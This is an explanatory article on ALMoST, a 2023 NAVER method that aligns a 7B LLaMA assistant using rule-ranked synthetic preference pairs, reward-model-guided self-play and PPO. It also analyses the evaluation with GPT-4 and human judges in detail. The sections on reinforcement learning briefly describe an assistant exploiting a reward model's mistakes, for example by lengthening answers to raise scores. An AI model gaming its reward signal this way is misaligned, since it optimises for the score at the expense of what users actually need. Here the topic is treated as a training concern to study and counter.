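# ALMoST: NAVER's method for aligning language models with synthetic feedback

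## What ALMoST was meant to replace

ALMoST, short for "Aligned Language Model with Synthetic Training dataset", is a method for turning a language model into a helpful assistant with very little human labelling. The name also refers to the 7-billion-parameter assistant trained this way. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), a team at the South Korean internet company NAVER working with Minjoon Seo of the university KAIST, introduced both in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*. People preferred ALMoST's answers to those of two open assistants of the time, choosing them over Alpaca's 55.0% of the time and Dolly-v2's 58.5% of the time. The margins are small, but they are notable because ALMoST used neither training data from an OpenAI model, as Alpaca did, nor data from a company's own staff, as Dolly-v2 did.

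Kim posted the first version on 23 May 2023 and a revision on 21 October. The team presented *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* as a poster at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, in Singapore that December. Kim and colleagues released their code and synthetic datasets, but their repository lists the trained models and the reinforcement learning code as "TBA". Outsiders can use the repository to retrain the reward model but have to supply their own code for that last training step.

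### The usual three stages

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not trained further. It has learned only to continue text, so when given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions of the same kind. The standard solution in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in the form OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its three stages.

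The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the base model trains on these demonstrations until it imitates them.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to a prompt and people rank them. Each ranking yields preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt with one marked better. A second model, the reward model, trains on these pairs to give any answer a single score. Only the difference between two scores matters, because it determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other. A one-point difference gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of about 73%, and no difference gives each answer 50%.

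The third stage is reinforcement learning. The assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model, because an assistant optimized for the score without limit ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

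The first two stages take a lot of human labour. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, trained them, wrote them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts, and the ranking data covered about 33,000. For each ranking prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs, so the reward model trained on roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts. The third stage used another 31,000 prompts but no labels. Even after screening and training, the contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

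Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which was built on a smaller GPT-3 model, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Smaller groups needed a way to get a similar improvement without a similar workforce.

### Copying a better model

By spring 2023 academic researchers no longer had to train a base model themselves. Meta had released the LLaMA family to them in February, after training each model for more than 80,000 GPU-hours, according to Databricks' *Hello Dolly* (2023). They still lacked the data to teach such a model to behave as an assistant.

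One way to align a language model was to train it on the output of a proprietary one. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started from 175 human-written instructions with answers. They prompted text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the InstructGPT line, to write more in the same style, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the resulting 52,000 examples. The data cost under $500 and the training run under $100. Five of the student authors then compared the two models in a blind test, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to text-davinci-003's 89. The Vicuna Team (2023), a group of students and professors from several universities, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. The training cost around $300.

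Both projects stopped after the first of the three stages. They had no rankings or reward model, and relied on whatever preference training OpenAI had given the models whose answers they copied.

Kim and colleagues objected to this dependence on proprietary models. OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models, which was one reason Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research. A group that copies ChatGPT's answers also learns little about how to produce such behaviour itself, because OpenAI did that work internally.

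A more damaging objection appeared in the same month as ALMoST, and Kim and colleagues discussed it in their paper. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge made from questions people had typed into a search engine, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's score fell from 17 to 10 after imitation training. ChatGPT scored 31.

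The imitators had learned to copy ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator 81% of the time. Crowd workers without special knowledge or the time to check took confident, well-organised answers to be correct.

Gudibande and colleagues did find uses for imitation. When they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on ChatGPT's answers to questions resembling Natural Questions, its score rose to 22. Imitation models also learned to avoid toxic text, as ChatGPT does. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly draws out what a base model already has, and that broad gains in knowledge have to come from a better base model.

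This criticism applies at least partly to ALMoST. ALMoST doesn't copy a proprietary model, but its second step still trains an assistant to imitate text that language models wrote. Nothing in the method adds facts that the models involved did not already have. If Gudibande and colleagues are right, ALMoST can at most change how the assistant answers, so that it addresses the question in a tone and format people like. That is a respectable goal for an alignment method, but it makes the choice of test important.

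### Asking people

The other way was to have people write the examples. Databricks, an American data company, had trained its first Dolly model on Alpaca's data, and customers immediately asked whether they could use it commercially. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told SiliconANGLE (2023) that the answer was "unfortunately 'no'", because of OpenAI's terms. The company then ran a contest among its 5,000 employees to write questions and answers from scratch. This produced about 15,000 examples and led to Dolly-v2, a model that any business could use. Databricks concedes on the model's description page, *dolly-v2-12b*, that it is "not a state-of-the-art model".

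Dolly-v2 uses Pythia as its base model, while Alpaca and ALMoST use LLaMA. ALMoST's 58.5% against Dolly-v2 therefore reflects differences in both training data and base model, so the result against Alpaca is a cleaner comparison of the training data.

OpenAssistant was far larger. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues recruited more than 13,500 volunteers online for *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023). The volunteers wrote prompts, played the assistant, and labelled and ranked one another's replies, producing 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Unlike the Dolly-v2 data, the collection included rankings, so it could supply data for all three stages of RLHF. Maintaining quality required a points system, leaderboards, human moderators and a "Trollboard" that ranked the worst-behaved contributors. A small number of very active volunteers wrote a large share of the text,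 so the data largely reflects their preferences.

Kim and colleagues objected to the amount of human work such data required, not to its quality. Few groups could organise that work once, let alone repeat it for another language or a newer model.

### Reward model first

ALMoST keeps all three components of RLHF but changes their order. InstructGPT needed demonstrations at the start because its reward model was built from the SFT model and the contractors needed reasonable answers to rank. ALMoST trains the reward model first and uses it to produce the demonstrations.

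1. Several base models answer the same prompt. They differ in size, and in the number and quality of the example dialogues that the researchers place before the question. A fixed ranking rule, which assumes that a larger model with more and better examples gives the better answer, turns the answers into preference pairs. The reward model trains on these pairs.
2. Language models then simulate conversations between a user and an assistant. At each turn the assistant side proposes several replies and the reward model picks the one to keep. Kim and colleagues call this reward-model-guided self-play (RMSP). The finished conversations serve as demonstrations for SFT.
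3. PPO trains the resulting assistant further against the same reward model. The paper's name for this step is reinforcement learning from synthetic feedback (RLSF).

"Synthetic feedback" here means preference pairs labelled by a rule about how the answers were produced. No person or model reads the two answers to decide which is better. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023), a survey of alignment goals, groups ALMoST with somewhat different methods, in which a language model scores or refines answers. The survey says the whole group lowers labour costs and avoids biases that human labellers introduce. The second advantage is doubtful for ALMoST, since its authors chose the rule and wrote some of the example dialogues, and both reflect their taste.

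With the new order, a flaw in the ranking rule, such as a preference for long answers, can also affect training twice. ALMoST uses the reward model to select the demonstrations and then to score the assistant trained on them. In InstructGPT the demonstrations came from people, so a flaw in the rankings could affect only the last stage.

ALMoST's rule favours larger models, but it compares only base models with each other. This makes it compatible with the InstructGPT result, in which contractors preferred a small model trained with RLHF to a model more than a hundred times its size that had not been through RLHF.

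### Eighty questions and a GPT-4 judge

To find out whether all this worked, Kim and colleagues compared assistants on the Vicuna Questions, a set of 80 open-ended prompts from the Vicuna Team. GPT-4 wrote the prompts under the team's direction, ten in each of eight categories such as roleplay, coding and mathematics, and Fermi problems (rough estimates of unknown quantities). Two assistants answer every prompt, and either people or GPT-4 decide which answer is better. When GPT-4 judges, it gives each answer a score out of 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail.

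The Vicuna Team called their evaluation "fun and non-scientific", and GPT-4's scores for Vicuna depended on which model it was compared with. Vicuna's answers earned a total of 704 points when GPT-4 graded them beside Alpaca's, but only 638 beside ChatGPT's. A score of 8 out of 10 therefore has no fixed meaning, and the scores are useful mainly for comparing the two answers in a pair.

That comparison is also flawed, because the verdict can depend on which answer comes first. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers from Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT to the same 80 questions, then swapped the order of the answers. Vicuna won 51.3% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. The verdict changed with the order on 37 of the 80 questions. The effect nearly disappeared when one model was clearly better.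 Against Alpaca-13B, Vicuna won 92.5% of the comparisons in either position, and only 4 verdicts changed.

Kim and colleagues dealt with GPT-4's preference for the first answer by showing it every pair in both orders, which gives 160 verdicts for each match between two assistants. In Wang and colleagues' data, Vicuna wins 41 of 80 comparisons when its answer is always shown first, and so appears slightly better than ChatGPT. When both orders are counted, it wins 60 of 160, or 37.5%. Using both orders cancels out the preference, but the 80 extra verdicts add less information than verdicts on 80 new questions would, and a judge that always picked the first answer would rate any two assistants as exactly tied.

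GPT-4 often disagrees with people even when the order of the answers is swapped. Wang and colleagues had three researchers judge the same Vicuna and ChatGPT answers and used the majority view as the reference. GPT-4 matched it 52.7% of the time with the original prompt, and 62.5% when it explained itself before scoring, gave several scores and saw both orders. Individual researchers matched the majority 71.7% of the time on average, though this figure is slightly inflated because each researcher's own judgment counted toward the majority.

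Later judges still have this problem. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of closely matched answers, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. The order of the answers varied between trials and one judge favoured whichever came first, so the 13.6% probably reflects order bias as well as randomness. Yagubyan recommends random order and repeated trials. By that standard, ALMoST's two readings per question were a sensible minimum for 2023.

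The human version of the test avoids the quirks of GPT-4, but Gudibande and colleagues found that crowd workers choosing between pairs of chat answers were swayed by style. GPT-4 showed the same tendency in their experiments, so agreement between human judges and GPT-4 would not rule out a shared bias toward style. A win on the Vicuna Questions is evidence that people like an assistant's answers, but much weaker evidence that those answers are true.

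The Vicuna Team moved on from its test within three months to a larger study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which found that most of the AI judges it examined favoured the first answer. Alpaca, Vicuna, Dolly-v2 and the first OpenAssistant models are far behind the assistants of 2026. ALMoST's scores against them show how it compared with models of similar size in 2023.

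## Building the comparisons and training the reward model

ALMoST's first step starts with ten handwritten queries and ends with a reward model trained on 13,687 preference pairs. Kim and colleagues used Self-Instruct, the 2022 method behind Alpaca's data, to have a language model write 10,000 queries. The code they later released starts with 100 handwritten queries instead of ten.

### Five ways to answer a query

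LLaMA base models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters then answered the queries. A base model is more likely to answer a question if the text before it shows an assistant answering questions, so the team placed one to five example dialogues, known as "shots", before each query.

Most of these dialogues came from the HHH prompt, named for "helpful, honest and harmless". Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had used it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* to make base models behave like assistants. Two of them wrote its 14 conversations ad hoc, about 4,600 words in total.

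The ALMoST team also prepared three dialogues of its own, called the Faithful prompt. The assistant's answers in these are better mainly because they are longer, more thorough and better formatted. In one dialogue, a user asks whether it matters to salt the water for spaghetti. The assistant gives a numbered list of four points, then a complete recipe when the user asks for one. One of the points is that salt raises the boiling point of the water, which can improve the texture of the pasta. But the one to two tablespoons per gallon that the answer recommends would raise it by less than 0.2 °C, too little to matter.

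The team combined models and prompts into five configurations, from best to worst:

- **A:** 30B model, three Faithful dialogues
- **B:** 30B model, five HHH dialogues
- **C:** 13B model, three HHH dialogues
- **D:** 7B model, three HHH dialogues
- **E:** 7B model, one HHH dialogue

Each configuration generated one answer to every query, and the ranking was always A, B, C, D, E, regardless of the answers' content. Five ranked answers give ten pairs, and in each pair the answer from the higher-ranked configuration counts as chosen. Ten thousand queries can therefore yield at most 100,000 pairs.

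### Evidence for the ranking

The ranking rule's three assumptions, about model size and the number and quality of the dialogues, can conflict. For example, setup A has better dialogues than setup B but fewer of them, so the team had to choose which mattered more, and they chose quality.

Kim and colleagues based their assumptions about model size and number of dialogues on the human comparisons in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, where the effects were modest. A 13-billion-parameter model beat a 3-billion one 66% of the time, and a 52-billion model beat the 13-billion one 55% of the time. The models in each pair differed roughly fourfold in size, whereas neighbouring LLaMA models differ only about twofold. The effect of more dialogues was even weaker, since a prompt with a single dialogue still beat one with more dialogues 44% and 47% of the time in two tests.

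Kim and colleagues also checked the assumptions on their own models by comparing eight configurations with Alpaca-7B on the Vicuna Questions, using 160 GPT-4 judgments for each.

| Model | Dialogues | Wins | Ties | Losses | Role in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1 HHH | 12 | 15 | 133 | E |
| 7B | 3 HHH | 12 | 14 | 134 | D |
| 7B | 5 HHH | 15 | 17 | 128 | none |
| 13B | 3 HHH | 17 | 17 | 126 | C |
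| 30B | 5 HHH | 39 | 21 | 100 | B |
| 7B | 3 Faithful | 52 | 14 | 94 | none |
| 13B | 3 Faithful | 59 | 19 | 82 | none |
| 30B | 3 Faithful | 77 | 13 | 70 | A |

The prompt mattered more than model size. Replacing three HHH dialogues with three Faithful ones raised the 7B model from 12 wins to 52 and the 13B model from 17 to 59, while going from 7B to 30B with the Faithful prompt added only 25 wins. The 7B model with the Faithful prompt also did better than the 30B model with five HHH dialogues. If the team had included responses from both in the training data and ranked them by model size, most of those labels would probably have been wrong. The team avoided this by giving the Faithful prompt only to the largest model.

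Part of the Faithful prompt's advantage may come from GPT-4's bias toward style, since the prompt produces longer and more structured answers. The 7B model's 40 extra wins therefore may not all reflect better quality.

The evidence that more dialogues improve the answers is very weak. D and E both use the 7B model and differ only in the number of dialogues, three for D and one for E, and each won 12 times against Alpaca. Both lost so often that the test could easily have missed a small difference between them, and comparing them directly would have been more informative. Without that comparison, there is little reason to think that D's answers were better than E's, yet pairs of D and E answers make up a tenth of all pairs before filtering.

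The other steps in the ranking do match the results, but the margins vary. B won 22 more times than C, while C won only five more times than D. These totals also cover many questions, whereas the reward model trains on individual pairs. A base model's output varies at random, so a strong configuration sometimes produces a bad answer and a weak one sometimes produces a good answer. Kim and colleagues concede that their assumptions "are often wrong" for this reason, and found that the resulting noise made reward-model training unstable. They added two filters to remove doubtful pairs.

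### The heuristic filter

One part of the heuristic filter discards answers that contain or begin with certain phrases, such as "I don't know" or "well". These phrases often signal a poor answer when they come from a base model. But "I don't know" is sometimes the right answer, and the filter removes the examples from which the reward model could learn when it is.

Human labels do not necessarily solve this problem. Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained reward models on human choices in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). When they tested their largest one on comparisons with known answers, it made three confident mistakes, each time scoring a thorough-sounding but misleading answer above one that admitted ignorance.

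The other part of the filter checks length, because the team had noticed that better answers tend to be longer and that a very short answer is often a failed generation. The filter keeps a pair if the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one or longer than M − S/2, where M and S are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths, in characters, of the five answers to that query. The team added the second condition because keeping only pairs with a longer chosen answer would have taught the reward model to equate length with quality.

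Suppose answers A to E have 600, 230, 30, 240 and 120 characters. The mean is 244 and the standard deviation 194, so the threshold is 244 − 97 = 147. The filter treats the ten pairs as follows:

- It keeps B over D. B is ten characters shorter than D, but it is above the threshold.
- It drops C over D and C over E. C has only 30 characters, so it is shorter than both D and E and also below the threshold.
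- It keeps the other seven pairs, because the chosen answer is longer in each. These include A over C and B over C, where the very short answer is the rejected one.

Eight of the ten pairs survive. As a side effect, filtering raises the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is longer, from seven in ten to seven in eight. The length check can only increase this share, because it never removes a pair whose chosen answer is longer. It creates more length bias than having no length check, but less than a strict "longer wins" filter would.

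### The As-is RM

The remaining filter is a separate reward model, which the team calls the As-is RM. It was trained on data from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites where users vote on answers. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* describes how to turn these votes into scores. An answer's score is the base-2 logarithm of one plus its votes, rounded to a whole number, with an extra point if the person who asked the question accepted it. An accepted answer with seven votes scores 4 and an unaccepted one with three votes scores 2, so the accepted answer is the chosen one when the two are paired.

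Kim and colleagues sampled about 20,000 pairs from an existing StackExchange dataset to train the As-is RM, although their results table lists 25,057. They then kept a synthetic pair only if the As-is RM also gave the chosen answer the higher score. The remaining 13,687 pairs are about 14% of the 100,000 possible, or just under 1.4 per query.

### Training on the pairs

The reward model is a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA adapted to output a single number. It receives a query and an answer, with no information about which configuration wrote the answer, so it has to find features of the text that separate chosen answers from rejected ones. The loss for one pair is

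loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the query, y₁ the chosen answer, y₂ the rejected answer and r the reward model's score. The function σ turns the score gap into a probability, as in InstructGPT's reward model. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* uses the same loss for human comparisons.

If the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, σ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With equal scores the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores one point lower, σ is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Wrongly ranked pairs change the model more, because the size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap is proportional to 1 − σ, which is 0.73 for the wrongly ranked pair and 0.27 for the correctly ranked one. Kim and colleagues' released training script goes through the data once, using 128 pairs per update, so 13,687 pairs give only about 107 updates.

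This loss can tolerate a lot of random error. If 90% of the labels for some type of pair are right, the loss is lowest when the better response scores 2.2 points higher. If only 60% are right, the best gap shrinks to 0.4 points but still has the correct sign. Consistent errors do more damage. If the higher-ranked configurations usually write longer answers, the reward model can lower its loss by rewarding length, whether or not the longer answers are more helpful.

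### How well it predicts human choices

Kim and colleagues tested the reward model on the "Helpful-base" part of HH-RLHF, the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model and chose the more helpful of two answers at each turn, producing about 44,000 comparisons. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the crowdworker's choice higher.

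The Anthropic model behaved much like a base model given the HHH prompt, so its answers were probably similar in style to many of ALMoST's training answers. In other respects the test was hard, because both answers in a pair came from the same model and should have differed less than answers from a 30B and a 7B model. Many of the conversations also had several turns, while the synthetic pairs covered only one.

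| Training data or method | Pairs | Accuracy (%) | Share of full human result, above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | – | 50.0 | 0% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | – | 59.4 | 43% |
| StackExchange votes | 25,057 | 63.7 | 63% |
| Synthetic pairs, both filters | 13,687 | 65.2 | 70% |
| Synthetic pairs, no As-is RM | – | 63.3 | 61% |
| Synthetic pairs, no heuristic filter | – | 55.5 | 25% |
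| Human comparisons, single-turn only | 11,738 | 65.2 | 70% |
| Human comparisons, all | 43,835 | 71.8 | 100% |

Training on the synthetic pairs gave the same accuracy as training on a similar number of single-turn human comparisons. That is a strong result for data that required almost no labelling, especially since only the human comparisons came from the same collection as the test data.

Kim and colleagues also say their reward model reaches 90% of the performance of one trained on all the human data. This figure comes from dividing the synthetic-data model's accuracy, 65.2%, by the human-data model's, 71.8%. It overstates the result, because random guessing would reach 70% by the same calculation. The human data raised accuracy 21.8 points above chance and the synthetic data raised it 15.2 points, about 70% as much. Compared with choosing the longer answer, the gains are 12.4 and 5.8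 points, so the synthetic data achieves less than half the improvement of the human data.

None of these reward models could have come close to 100%, because the human choices are inconsistent. Bai and colleagues compared their own judgments with the crowdworkers' on about 320 examples from their wider dataset and agreed only about 63% of the time. They suspected that this sample was unrepresentative, but the low agreement suggests that 65.2% is a better result than it would be on a test with clear right answers.

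Removing the heuristic filter lowered accuracy to 55.5%, below the accuracy of always choosing the longer answer. The ranking rule therefore did not produce a useful reward model without the filter, even with the As-is RM used to check its labels. Most of the improvement over chance depended on the filter's short list of phrases and length threshold.

Kim and colleagues argue that the heuristic filter keeps the reward model from developing a length bias, and point out that the model beats the longer-answer baseline. That comparison shows that the reward model learned something besides length, but not how much length still affects its scores. A model that scored most pairs by length and the rest by quality could also reach 65%. A better test would compare its accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer answer with its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the shorter one.

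### Counting the human input

Kim and colleagues count 18 human annotations in their method: ten starting queries and eight example dialogues. The eight match the five HHH and three Faithful dialogues in use. For comparison, Kim and colleagues give about 200 annotations for Dromedary, an assistant that Zhiqing Sun and colleagues presented in the same month. Sun's team wrote 195 starting prompts, 16 principles for good answers, and five examples to help a base model follow those principles.

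The count of 18 is a fair measure of new writing, but it leaves out the about 20,000 pairs, ranked by StackExchange users' votes, that were used to train the As-is RM. Those votes already existed and were free to download, but they are still human judgments about which of two answers is better, the kind of information synthetic feedback is supposed to replace.

Removing the As-is RM lowered accuracy from 65.2% to 63.3%, so most of the result does not depend on StackExchange votes. But a reward model trained only on those votes reached 63.7%, slightly more than the synthetic pairs alone. On this test, the synthetic data was therefore about as useful as freely available human data, and combining the two added less than two points to either. Even that gain is uncertain, because the standard test set contains about 2,300 pairs (5% of the comparisons), which gives each figure a sampling error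 of about one point.

The heuristic filter matters more than the votes, and it is also missing from the tally. It took little labour, but it reflects the team's judgment about what a bad answer looks like. The pipeline that Kim and colleagues released keeps this filter but omits the As-is RM, so a group that generates new pairs with it uses no StackExchange votes and should expect a reward model closer to the 63.3% version.

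## Training the assistant and judging the result

The reward model can score answers but cannot write them. In ALMoST's second step it picks the training examples for a model that can.

### Simulated conversations

For reward-model-guided self-play (RMSP), Kim and colleagues had LLaMA-30B play the assistant, using the Faithful prompt. A language model also played the user. At each turn, LLaMA-30B wrote four replies and the reward model chose among them, which is also called rejection sampling. Limited computing resources kept the number at four.

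Selecting replies this way can improve the data even when the reward model is unreliable. Suppose half of the 30B model's replies are good, and the reward model scores a good reply above a bad one 65% of the time, roughly its accuracy on human comparisons. If its errors follow the same σ formula as its training loss, choosing from four replies raises the share of good ones from 50% to about 61%. A perfect reward model would raise it to 94%, because it would fail only when all four replies were bad.

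The team fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the roughly 20,000 demonstrations that the simulation produced. The training script that Kim and colleagues later released goes through the data three times with 64 demonstrations per update, which makes about 940 updates, compared with about 107 for the reward model. The script also cuts each conversation off at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a long first answer can cause later turns to be left out of training.

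The 7B model trains on the finished conversations without the Faithful prompt, so it learns to answer by default the way the larger model answered when prompted with three example dialogues. Askell and colleagues introduced this idea in 2021 as "context distillation". RMSP adds a larger teacher and selects among its replies.

### What the selection adds

To measure the effect of the reward model, Kim and colleagues also trained assistants on ordinary self-play, in which no reward model chooses among the replies. GPT-4 compared each assistant with Alpaca-7B on the 80 Vicuna Questions, judging each pair of replies in both orders, for a total of 160 comparisons. The win rates of 54.3%, 40.0% and 15.0% correspond to 87, 64 and 24 wins. The table also includes the base models' results from the same test.

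| Model | Prompt | Reward model used | Wins out of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, trained on RMSP | Faithful, for the teacher | yes | 87 |
| 7B, trained on self-play | Faithful, for the teacher | no | 64 |
| 7B, trained on self-play | HHH, for the teacher | no | 24 |
| 30B base model | Faithful, before each question | no | 77 |
| 7B base model | Faithful, before each question | no | 52 |

The reward model added 23 wins, and replacing the HHH prompt with the Faithful prompt added 40. The Faithful prompt's three carefully written dialogues again improved the result more than any other part of the method.

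Without the reward model, the trained 7B assistant did worse than the prompted 30B model. With it, the assistant did at least as well, though its lead of ten wins could be chance. This is useful in practice because a 7B model with no prompt takes much less computation to run than a 30B model that must process three long dialogues before every question.

Some of the 23 wins may reflect GPT-4's bias toward style, because a reward model that favours long answers would fill the training data with them. The other test in the comparison, a multiple-choice test called Static HHH (described below), depends less on GPT-4's preferences and shows a much smaller effect. The assistant trained with RMSP scored 67.8% and the one trained on ordinary self-play scored 66.0%, a difference of four questions out of 221.

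### Reinforcement learning against the same scores

The last step starts from the fine-tuned 7B assistant. Kim and colleagues took the opening queries from the RMSP conversations, discarded the replies, and had the assistant write new ones for the reward model to score. PPO then adjusted the assistant to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − λ log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to query x, π(y|x) is the probability that the assistant in training gives that answer, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the SFT model gives it. The second term estimates the KL divergence, a measure of how far the assistant has moved from the SFT model. Kim and colleagues set its weight, λ, to 0.05.

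If training makes each token in a 200-token answer 10% more likely on average, the log of the probability ratio is 200 × log 1.1, or about 19, and the penalty is 0.05 × 19, or about 0.95. The change increases the net reward only if it raises the score by more than that. A one-point gain, enough for a predicted preference of 73%, only slightly exceeds the penalty.

As in InstructGPT, the penalty keeps the assistant from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The reward model is most likely to make mistakes on text unlike its training pairs. Such text is usually very improbable under the SFT model, so producing it incurs a large penalty.

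A penalty weight of 0.05 is still a weak constraint. The assistant that maximises this objective exactly gives each answer a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). With λ at 0.05 and unscaled scores, a one-point advantage in score multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e²⁰, about 485 million. PPO stops long before reaching this optimum, so the limited amount of training probably did as much as the penalty to keep the assistant close to the SFT model. The penalty also does nothing about reward model errors that favour answers similar to the SFT model's own. For example, if the reward model prefers longer answers, PPO can lengthen them with little penalty because the SFT model already gives fairly long ones.

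Some later recipes drop the penalty. For example, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a widely used library for training language models, lists a coefficient of zero in its settings for GSPO, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. Dropping the penalty is easier to justify when a program can check whether an answer is right than when the reward is a learned estimate of what people like.

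### Choosing between given answers

Kim and colleagues used two multiple-choice tests. In Static HHH, by Askell and colleagues, a model chooses the better of two responses, so guessing would score 50%. The test has 221 questions: 59 on helpfulness, 58 on harmlessness, 61 on honesty and 43 others. TruthfulQA has 817 questions written to elicit popular falsehoods, and the team used the version in which the model picks one answer from a list.

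PPO raised the Static HHH score only from 67.8% to 68.8%, or from 150 correct answers to 152. That is less than the sampling error, which is about three percentage points on a test of this size. The TruthfulQA score rose from 31.5% to 38.0%, or about 53 more correct answers. This gain is nearly three times its standard error, so PPO very likely had a real effect, but the assistant still answered more than 60% of the questions wrong.

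At every size tested, ALMoST models scored higher than Alpaca, Dolly-v2 and OpenAssistant on all parts of Static HHH and on TruthfulQA. They did not beat Vicuna on all of these tests, but the PPO assistant had the highest score of any model on the helpfulness questions, including models with 13 billion parameters. This is consistent with its reward model being trained on pairs of answers that differ mostly in thoroughness.

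The assistant's honesty score fell during PPO, while its helpfulness and harmlessness scores rose. Kim and colleagues explain that "honesty" in Static HHH concerns expressing uncertainty, whereas TruthfulQA measures resistance to misleading questions. The honesty score may have fallen because the heuristic filter had removed the examples in which "I don't know" was the better answer. This explanation is untested, and there are only 61 honesty questions, so each one changes the score by 1.6 points.

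On Static HHH, the reward model answered 168 questions correctly (76.0%), compared with 152 for the assistant trained against it and 165 (74.7%) for Vicuna-7B. Its three-question lead over Vicuna could easily be chance. Its 16-question lead over the assistant is more informative. Askell and colleagues had seen the same pattern, which makes sense because the test involves comparing two finished answers, exactly what a reward model learns to do. An assistant has to learn to write good answers, and its training doesn't carry over all of the reward model's ability to recognise them.

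### What people preferred

For the human study, Kim and colleagues showed three workers two 7B-class assistants' answers to each of the 80 Vicuna Questions and asked which was more helpful, harmless and honest, with ties allowed. The workers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study's reported percentages all match whole numbers of questions out of 80, so each question seems to have received one combined verdict.

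The PPO assistant won 44 of the 80 questions against Alpaca (55.0%) and 47 against Dolly-v2 (58.8%). The abstract of Kim and colleagues' paper gives the second figure as 58.5%, which is probably a misprint for 58.8%, since no whole number of wins out of 80 questions or 240 individual votes comes to 58.5%.

The strength of these wins as evidence depends heavily on the number of ties. Without ties, the result against Alpaca was 44 wins to 36 losses, and a given side would get at least 44 wins about 22% of the time if the two assistants were equally good. The equivalent figure for the 47 wins against Dolly-v2, also assuming no ties, is about 7%. With 20 ties, the Alpaca result would be 44 to 16, which would be very unlikely if the assistants were equally good. In the text of their paper, Kim and colleagues give the number of ties for only two matches, where they made up 25% and 36% of the verdicts.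 The true margin over Alpaca is therefore probably wider than "55%" suggests. With 80 questions, the win rate is still uncertain by about 11 points in either direction, and this range doesn't account for whether the prompts resemble what users want.

One of the two matches with reported ties compared the PPO assistant with its SFT predecessor. PPO won 30, tied 29 and lost 21. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the reinforcement learning step works. The evidence is weak, because if the two models were equally good, PPO would still win 30 or more of the 51 untied comparisons about 13% of the time. PPO was also the most complicated step to run, and people often could not tell its output from the SFT model's.

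The other match was against Vicuna, which was trained to copy ChatGPT, an approach with legal and scientific drawbacks. People preferred Vicuna: ALMoST won 20, tied 20 and lost 40. Kim and colleagues call ALMoST "competitive with Vicuna" while conceding "significant room for improvement", but it lost twice as often as it won and is clearly behind. The loss to Vicuna is the only result in the human study that is statistically solid regardless of what happened in the other matches.

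### GPT-4 as the judge, and a change of headline

GPT-4 ranked the assistants much as people did. It preferred the PPO assistant to Dolly-v2, Alpaca and the SFT model, and it preferred Vicuna to the PPO assistant by a wider margin than people had. It also rated fewer comparisons as ties.

In the May 2023 version, Kim and colleagues put GPT-4's evaluations first. The abstract reported that the 7B assistant beat open models with 12 to 13 billion parameters about 75% of the time on average. The October version puts the human results first and keeps the comparison with larger models (Alpaca-13B, OpenAssistant-12B and Dolly-v2-12B) as a supporting result.

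The change made the headline result less impressive but more trustworthy. Larger opponents should be harder to beat, yet ALMoST won 75% of comparisons against them under GPT-4 and only 55% against 7B models under human judges. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because a judge that rarely calls a tie records more wins and more losses, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The opponents also differed, since people did not judge OpenAssistant. GPT-4's bias toward style may also have raised ALMoST's win rate.

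### What the assistant lost

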